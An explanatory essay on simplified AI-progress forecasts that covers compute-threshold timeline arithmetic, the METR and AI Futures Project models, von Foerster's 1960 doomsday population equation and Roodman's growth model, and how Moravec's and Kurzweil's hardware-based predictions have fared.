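# Reductionist scenarios of AI progress: what simplified projections leave out and how they have fared

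## What a reductionist scenario of AI progress is

A reductionist scenario of AI progress describes the future of artificial intelligence using a few aggregate quantities, such as the computing power that goes into AI systems, and assumed relations between them. Its author estimates how large each quantity is now, assumes how fast it will grow, and works out what follows. The result is usually a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

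These dates can move a long way in a few months. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, which builds computer models of AI progress. Before this revision, even the most bullish of them gave such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

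### One quantity, one growth rate, one threshold

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Developers can buy more compute, and they can also find algorithms that need less of it. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result takes a fifth of the operations it took last year, algorithms have improved fivefold. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that gain. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, so effective compute at first grows about thirteenfold a year.

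The simplest scenario needs only one such quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI requires a million times the effective compute of today's best system. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in six years, so a model that starts in January 2027 projects AGI in January 2033. If it grows threefold a year instead, the same gap takes 12.6 years to close, and the date moves to the summer of 2039. In general, the waiting time in years is log *G* / log *g*, where *G* is the size of the gap (here a million) and *g* is the yearly growth factor.

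Under the formula, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by one year if growth is tenfold a year, and by about two years if it is threefold. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more when the gap is wider, because the error compounds every year. Even a well-tracked growth rate leaves the date uncertain. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the toy model gives a wait of 10 years at the low end of that range and 7.7 years at the high end.

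Unlike growth rates, the threshold usually has no data behind it. One way to set it is to estimate how much computation the brain does, as Erdil (2025) does in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He takes the brain to perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so a human "training run" comes to 10^24 FLOP. Leading AI systems passed that figure about two years before he wrote, but they did not match people across the board. Erdil reasonably concludes that their algorithms were still worse than the brain's in many domains. The threshold therefore has to account for how much better the algorithms must get, which nobody knows how to measure. The "biological anchors" models, which used the same approach far more carefully, also had to guess at it.

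The gap and the growth rate are parameters, which are numbers a modeller feeds into a model. The toy model also contains structural assumptions, which are choices about what quantities to include and how they connect. It assumes that effective compute is what matters, that growth stays constant, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Anyone can change a parameter in a minute, but changing the structure means writing a different model.

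METR's note lists parameters and structural choices separately. One parameter is how much efficiency must increase for AI to go from doing half of AI research and development to doing 73% of it. The note allows values from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The median date for near-complete automation falls before 2036 unless this value exceeds 37-fold and returns to software research diminish steeply. One structural choice is that AI approaches full automation of research without ever reaching it, whereas the AI Futures Project's model allows coding to become fully automated.

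Sometimes a single parameter contains a disputed assumption about a model's structure. The AI Futures Project's model relied on the time horizon for its dates. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. One of the model's 33 parameters looks like a growth rate but determines the kind of curve the model produces, because it sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. METR found that this input alone could move the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, and that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or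 whether any finite one would.

### Extrapolation, simulation, story and forecast

A reductionist scenario can reach its readers in four forms, and people often take one for another.

A trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future and assumes only that the pattern will hold. Erdil thinks this is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. He points to a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table leaves out answering questions, writing programs, generating images and doing mathematics, so there was no trend in them to extrapolate.

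A simulation model calculates how several quantities affect one another. In METR's model, better software automates more research, and the added research improves the software further. Human labour and compute grow on schedules that the modeller sets in advance. The modeller runs the model many times, with parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges, and gets a spread of dates.

A scenario in the ordinary sense is one possible path told as a story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is such a story, supported by a simulation. The writer has to pick one branch at every fork, even when the odds are close to equal, so the complete path is much less likely than any single step in it.

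A probability forecast is a person's or group's judgement of how likely something is by a given time. Forecasters may use a model but disagree with its output, so the output should not be quoted as their opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in January 2026 Eli Lifland expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than his model projected. He expected AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

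### The most likely year and the even-odds year

Forecasters can summarise a spread of possible arrival dates by its median or its mode. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two coincide when the spread is symmetrical, but spreads of arrival dates rarely are.

In a hundred runs of an imaginary simulation, eight reach AGI in 2028, 17 in 2029, 13 in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 7 in 2032. Most of the other 46 reach it later, some of them decades later, and a few never do. The mode, or most likely year, is 2029, even though three runs in four have not reached AGI by the end of that year. The median is 2032, the year in which the fiftieth run reaches AGI. An average would be useless because some runs never reach it.

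The lopsidedness comes partly from the arithmetic of the toy model. If the yearly gain is half an order of magnitude, one, or one and a half, evenly spread around one, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes twelve, six or four years respectively. The slow case lands six years after the middle one, and the fast case only two years before it. The AI Futures Project gave a second cause in an exchange with a reader: growth in compute and human labour slows the further ahead one projects, which stretches the late tail further.

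A third summary is the date a model gives when it is run once with every parameter set to its median value. This is the median date if only one input is uncertain, but with many uncertain inputs it can differ significantly from the median, as the AI Futures Project warns about its own results.

### Why anyone simplifies this much

Forecasters use simple arithmetic because no theory of intelligence lets them calculate the future of AI properly, though six lines of it may seem too few to capture the future of a technology. Erdil, for example, asks how much computation it would take to find algorithms as good as the brain's. His range runs from what developers have already used (10^26 to 10^30 FLOP) up to 10^45, a ceiling he takes from physical limits on what evolution could have computed. He spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. If the total computation used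 rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover about a fifth of that range, which gives a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but thinks the real figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. The estimate reflects uncertainty rather than measurement, but readers can see each step and dispute it.

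Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using an implicit model, whose hidden assumptions nobody has checked for consistency or compared with data. By that argument, people who dismiss AI projections because progress "feels" slower or faster than the curve are also relying on an unexamined model. Writing a model down lets other people replicate it and vary its inputs to find out which ones matter. Epstein also distinguishes explanation from prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when the next one will strike. A model of AI progress could likewise be right about what drives progress but useless for predicting the year in which something will happen.

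METR's model took about 15 hours to build and write up and has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's had 33. METR defends the simpler model by arguing that large models can be more accurate but can also be more sensitive to modelling assumptions, harder to understand, and prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

The classic treatment of this choice is an ecology paper, Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). It begins with what Levins calls the brute-force approach, a model that mirrors nature one to one. Such a model of populations that evolve, age and compete all at once would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not solve the equations, and the solution would mean nothing to a human reader.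 So biologists simplify, and Levins argues that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality and made exact short-term predictions about particular species. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions, left out time lags, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two things would be larger.

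Most reductionist scenarios of AI make the same trade-off as the physicists Levins described. They apply one general mechanism and predict a precise date, but leave out most of what happens inside companies and governments. The date is the output that depends most on those missing details. Levins's own strategy, which gives up precision instead, would yield statements such as "slower algorithmic progress delays AGI more when the gap is wide", which are less interesting but probably true.

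Philosophers have contested the trade-off. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) discusses an objection by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who argue that in some cases the three properties cannot vary independently. If so, a gain in one does not necessarily mean a loss in another. AI forecasting needs only the weaker claim that, because the system is complex and the modeller's time and data are limited, effort put into one property is not available for the others.

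Levins's remedy was to build several models of the same problem, each with different simplifications, and to trust what they agree on. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote, and *Forty years of 'the strategy'* treats the defence of multiple idealised models as the core of his paper. METR's note makes a similar claim when it reports that the conclusions of the AI Futures Project's model are "fairly robust to simplifications". The agreement between the two models lends those conclusions some support, but not much, because the models are not independent. METR's smaller model is derived from the AI Futures Project's, and the note describes its parameter ranges as educated guesses taken partly from other timelines models.

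Levins also described a drawback of aggregation that applies closely to effective compute. Many different situations can produce the same summary quantity, so nobody can work out from the quantity alone which one produced it. A thousandfold rise in effective compute could come from new chips, which need factories and electricity, or from better algorithms, which need researchers and experiments. The two would stall for different reasons, and a forecaster who sees only the total can't tell which kind of stall to expect.

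### Three ways a projection can mislead

A projection can mislead because its answer is wrong, its stated confidence is wrong, or readers misread it.

A reductionist scenario can underestimate or overestimate AI progress. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued in an influential economics paper on which jobs computers might take over that computers' abilities would depend on how well programmers could write rules for every contingency. As Erdil recounts, deep learning overturned that assumption within a decade, and systems now do many tasks that nobody has ever written rules for. If the growth rate in the toy model is set too high, the projected date passes without the expected advance.

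Errors in a forecast's confidence are harder to detect. A simulation's range of results reflects only what its author allowed to vary. Every run uses the same equations, so the range will be too narrow if those equations are in doubt. Lifland allowed for this in April 2025. Two versions of his group's model put the median arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028, but his own estimate was 2030, partly because the model might be "confused". One outcome seldom shows whether such an adjustment was the right size. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so it takes a record of many forecasts to tell bad luck from overconfidence.

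The third fault can occur even when the projection is sound. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that *AI 2027* had postponed its prediction. The AI Futures Project objected that some of the articles implied it had once been confident of 2027, and that several compared its old mode with the date a newer model gave with median parameters. Part of the apparent delay came from this switch from a mode to a median-based date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to December 2030. The group shares some of the blame, since it admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

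## Von Foerster's population curve, which reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* that fitted two thousand years of world population. The equation gives an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so anyone can compare the whole curve with what happened. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted the same kind of equation to the world economy, and people who forecast AI used his result to argue that growth could explode.

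### Each doubling takes half the time left

A population that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. In many species growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food, a pattern biologists had found in fruit flies kept in milk bottles. Von Foerster's group argued that people are an exception because they communicate and so can cooperate against natural hazards, which a large population may do better than a small one. The group therefore made the growth rate rise with population size. This produces superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Their equation describes hyperbolic growth, an extreme kind of superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

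They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling therefore uses up about half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8. An unlimited number of doublings fits in before the final date, which is how the total gets to infinity.

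The exact day was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that the group picked the date first, because he can't see how they would have fitted all three constants at once in the age of the slide rule. With the date fixed, the equation becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is easier to fit.

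Putting four years into the equation gives the figures below. The actual totals are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation | Actual population | Yearly growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

For 40 years the curve stayed within about an eighth of the actual population, and for most of that time it was too low. The mathematician Brad Willms calculates in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, the halfway point. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that it fell below the curve from around 1993. A small disagreement is to be expected here, since the curve and the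 actual population were nearly equal at the time. By 2020 the equation gave more than three times the actual population.

The problem showed in the growth rate much sooner than in the total. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The equation gives only 1.7% for 1968, so population was then growing faster than the curve implied. By 1980 the equation required 2.1% and rising, but the actual rate had already passed its peak. The total took more than another decade to fall below the curve because population had built up a lead.

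### What the equation left out

Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen told Gibbs. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. Another explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

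If either account is right, the same progress that had let populations grow ever faster also caused the decline, by giving people reasons to have smaller families. The equation included only the first of these effects.

The paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to an estimated half of its level at the time. Sixty-six years later the global birth rate is slightly under half its 1960 level, as Mapping Ignorance notes, but no central mechanism caused the decline. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found a letter in von Foerster's archive from a woman in Nova Scotia who had foreseen this possibility. She wrote in November 1960 that if women could choose how many children to have, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated".

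It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster took his doomsday prediction. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue in cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), and describes it as a demonstration that extrapolation fails when a system can regulate itself. MacEachern is less certain, since von Foerster defended the paper in *Science* without ever saying he was joking. The subtitle was at least conditional: population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless presented him as the latest man "to cry extinction of the human race".

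The data points typically lay within about 7% of the curve, but all of them came from before the worldwide fall in fertility, so the good fit was no evidence that the condition would continue to hold. The error of five and a half years measured how precisely the data determined the date, assuming the equation was right. Even with the date moved to the late end of that range and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives about 15 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real figure.

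The group also offered something close to a hindcast, which tests a model on past data to see whether it reproduces what came next. They calculated how closely three past rulers could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Despite the narrowing errors, the exercise could only show that the pattern had been stable up to then, because all three rulers lived in the same demographic era.

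### Roodman's model of the world economy

Roodman replaced population with gross world product, or GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His data start in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 prices. The core of the model is

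growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is GWP, *s* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The matching exponent in von Foerster's equation was about 1, so a doubling of population doubled its growth rate.

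The full model adds two terms to the right-hand side of the equation. One is a steady gain or loss, such as machines wearing out. The other is a random shock at every instant. The shocks have lasting effects because a lucky invention makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster. When Roodman simulated alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not reached it by 5000 CE.

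He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it barely changed the conclusion. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. The range and the probability both hold only if the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong must be far larger than 1 in 10^69.

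Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes an infinity as a sign that a model no longer applies, because some factor that was safe to ignore has started to matter. For example, inventions take time to spread, and that delay alone rules out infinite output, though output could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than textbook models imply and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion if the long-run pattern continues.

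### From population to AI

The case for applying this to AI depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can use the same method of growing wheat, even though two can't use the same plot. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output doubles. If its technology doubles as well, output quadruples. In Roodman's worked example, the larger output then pays for larger investments, so every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold.

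For most of history, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that this loop broke when population growth slowed, because wealth no longer produced more researchers. AI might repair the loop, because a company can buy AI systems to do research instead of waiting for people to be born and educated. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, derives an earlier milestone from the same model, a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Conventional extrapolations put growth at about 3% a year or less.

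Critics can object that nobody measured the ancient economy. The historians whose population figures Roodman used said that they hadn't pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Roodman replies that China and Rome took censuses, and that most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so a rough population count also gives a rough figure for output. He left out the years before 10,000 BCE because the numbers for them are even more speculative.

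That is a fair answer for the overall rise in output. Output grew about 46,000-fold over the period, so a twofold error around 5000 BCE would barely change the trend. Thin data are a bigger problem when choosing between growth curves of different shapes. The economist Robin Hanson, also working with very long-run estimates of GWP, modelled history as a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last, rather than as a single smooth acceleration. He still suggested that output in the next phase would double in a matter of days.

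The slowdown since about 1960 is harder to answer. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given point and simulating the next one. The actual economy of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and those of 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four points since 1990 were all low. The high and low results come in runs, whereas they would show no pattern if the model described the randomness correctly. This suggests that the industrial revolution changed how the economy grows and that something changed again in the 20th century.

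In the simple equation, without the extra terms, the time left before infinity is 1 / (*B* × growth rate). For infinity to arrive in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives about 50 years, which moves the date to the late 2060s.

Roodman replies that history contains earlier slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation. He also argues that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. Standard economic models produce it only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Once he lets output feed back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs. In his illustrative model, this holds even if ideas get harder to find at several times the rate he estimates from American data.

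Davidson explains more directly why economic growth hasn't accelerated since 1880. If new ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population can keep economic growth steady but can't speed it up. Growth would accelerate again if more output produced more people.

His explanation is persuasive, but it makes the explosion in growth depend on whether AI can stand in for the missing researchers. We need evidence about AI to tell whether it can, because 12,000 years of GWP data can't show that. The long-run record is still a reason not to dismiss an explosion as unprecedented, since growth has sped up enormously before, but it gives no particular support to 2047.

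### Before the curve reaches infinity

A hyperbolic curve has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity, because no physical quantity can become infinite. That date is therefore not a forecast of when anything will happen. It is more useful to ask how early the curve will fail and why. Von Foerster's curve failed more than 30 years early, at a population of under 6 billion, when there was still plenty of room for more people.

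The finite date also comes from the choice of equation. Roodman describes an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also speed each other up, but whose solutions can grow ever faster without reaching infinity at any date. A curve like that and one that does reach infinity could stay close together through all the historical data and diverge only in the future, so no one could yet check which was right.

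Close to the date when von Foerster's curve reaches infinity, a small error in that date greatly changes the predicted population. Moving the date five and a half years earlier or later gives between 3.2 and 4.0 billion people for 1975, but between 15 and 131 billion for 2020. The data therefore constrain the most dramatic-sounding forecasts least. The time-horizon curve behind *AI 2027*, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, has the same weakness.

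## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating human-level AI from computer speed

The computing power a dollar buys has also grown along a steepening curve. In the 1980s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used that curve to estimate when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the method in 1999 and 2005 and predicted human-level AI for 2029, a date he has kept since.

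### From the retina to the brain

Moravec published a version of the calculation in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and movement, and engineers had already written programs that do a similar job for robots.

The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

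Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

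He then plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy each year since 1900. He chose a low price because a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of the brain. Doubling every year would close that gap in about 2016, every 18 months in 2024, and every two years in 2033. Moravec's answer was "before 2030".

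Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed much more than his predicted date for human-level AI, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In 1988 he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and in 1998 by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

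| Forecast | Operations a second for one brain | When the hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | After about ten years of spending on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Before 2030 for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2019, in a personal computer |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 2023 for $1,000 |

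Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI rose tenfold, but his date stayed near 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He counted signals between clusters of neurons in the cortex instead and got 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold increase in the estimate delays the date by less than seven years.

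### Would better programs follow?

Moravec expected AI to advance as hardware improved because he concluded from the field's history that it had been short of computing power for thirty years. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled yearly, and they began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles cross-country.

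The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster chips would not supply that knowledge. Moravec replied that intelligence needed both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but that computing power was the main limit on progress for now.

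Moravec supported this with a toy model. A thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, computer power doubles yearly, and they reach human-level AI in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten and spends the money on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked a rule for how much progress a given mix of researchers and machines produces. Without one, the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of people once the hardware is cheap. Recent simulations such as METR's include such a rule.

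Moravec did allow time for the software. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with his 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became affordable. He based those twenty years on his own judgement, not on the price curve.

### Kurzweil's faster curve

Kurzweil turned the price curve into a general "law of accelerating returns". Information technologies improve exponentially, he argues, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he puts it as an equation:

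*dW/dt* = *k* × e^(*ct*) × *W*

Here *W* is knowledge of how to build computers, *k* is a constant, and the middle term stands for the money and other resources going into computing, which grow exponentially. If those resources stayed fixed, knowledge would grow exponentially. Because they grow, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic equations like von Foerster's, but found the infinite knowledge they imply hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

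Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, and that simulating the behaviour of every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19. He fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines and projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second around 2023.

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that they would largely master it by 2029, when an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing so well that judges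 take it for a person.

### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's forecast for large machines came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate in *Mind Children* of the brain's computing power. No human-level AI followed. Moravec noted that such machines were not available for robotics, and that the self-navigating vehicles of the day used about a billion operations a second, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy.

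Kurzweil's own figures show that the computing power of a $1,000 machine has grown more slowly than he projected. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. His 2005 formula implied a rise of about 220,000-fold by 2023, about 20 times the actual gain. Computing per dollar doubled every 16 months instead of every year or less.

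Applying the real gain to the formula's starting value for 2005 gives roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 in 2023. That is five times Moravec's threshold and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. By this rough estimate, Moravec's hardware date held, since $1,000 computing reached his threshold in the early 2020s. Kurzweil's brain-scale computer, which he had expected in 2019 or 2023, would arrive around 2029 at the recent pace. He had expected a computer as powerful as a thousand brains by 2029, so the machine available then would fall short by a factor of a thousand. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule".

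A hostile blog post, *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), makes the miss look larger by comparing Kurzweil's prediction with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, about 1/1,800 of the predicted speed. Graphics cards offered more computation per dollar and would have been a fairer comparison, though they would also have fallen well short.

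Comparing only speed favors Moravec. He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. A graphics card fast enough to meet his speed target has a few tens of gigabytes of memory, thousands of times less.

By the time a $1,000 computer could perform Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, AI could write essays and pass bar exams, as Kurzweil points out. But developers trained those models in data centres and could not have done so on a $1,000 computer.

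### Training, data and money

Both men forecast when a computer could run a human-level AI but left out the computing needed to train it. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 30 years. A computer of the same speed would also need 30 years to perform that many, not counting any failed attempts. In 1998, Moravec suggested a way around this in which "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, would do the learning and manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. Such a computer could do the 30 years' work in 11 days. This is close to how companies now build AI, but his forecast did not include the factory machine's cost or date. Ajeya Cotra's later brain-based estimates do count training.

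Neither curve includes data or software. Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, but developers got further by training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing. Moravec thought robots would do better with methods more specialised than neural networks.

Moravec also underestimated how much anyone would spend. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at low cost. That was reasonable in 1998, but companies can copy a trained model, so one expensive training run can serve millions of customers. Since 2005, computing per dollar has grown about 1.7-fold a year, while training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year. Over a decade, 1.7-fold growth gives about a 200-fold increase, and fourfold growth gives a millionfold increase. Most of the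 difference came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

Leaving out training makes a forecast too early, but also leaving out the growth in spending partly offsets this error by making the forecast later. Nobody in 1998 could have known that the two errors would partly cancel, though the physicists Levins described had hoped for the same in their own models.

The best defence of Moravec is that he was right about what was holding AI back. Brundage (2015) explains in *Modeling Progress in AI* that faster chips allowed deep learning to use larger networks and more data. They also let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress in algorithms resulted from better hardware. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that in several fields algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to performance as hardware had. If those were the only two sources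 of progress, hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of it. This supports Moravec against Hanson on whether computing power was a main limit. It doesn't show that human-level AI begins at 10^14 operations a second, or at any other estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Where 2029 stands in late 2026

Kurzweil's date has moved from the fringe to the early side of expert opinion. When he published it in 2005, many critics called his timeline overoptimistic or the idea impossible. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on compute gave central estimates in the 2030s. The median in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047, but the survey dates from 2023. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is earlier than Kurzweil's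 date, but it covers only AI research, not every human skill.

Three years remain, so the prediction can't be judged yet. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but less for his reasoning. He expected hardware to become cheaper than it has, and he expected developers to build AI by drawing on brain scans, but they used other methods.

### Grading Kurzweil's other predictions

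Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded the 2009 list himself. Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups together give the 86% accuracy rate that, according to *Futurist predictions*, people often repeat.

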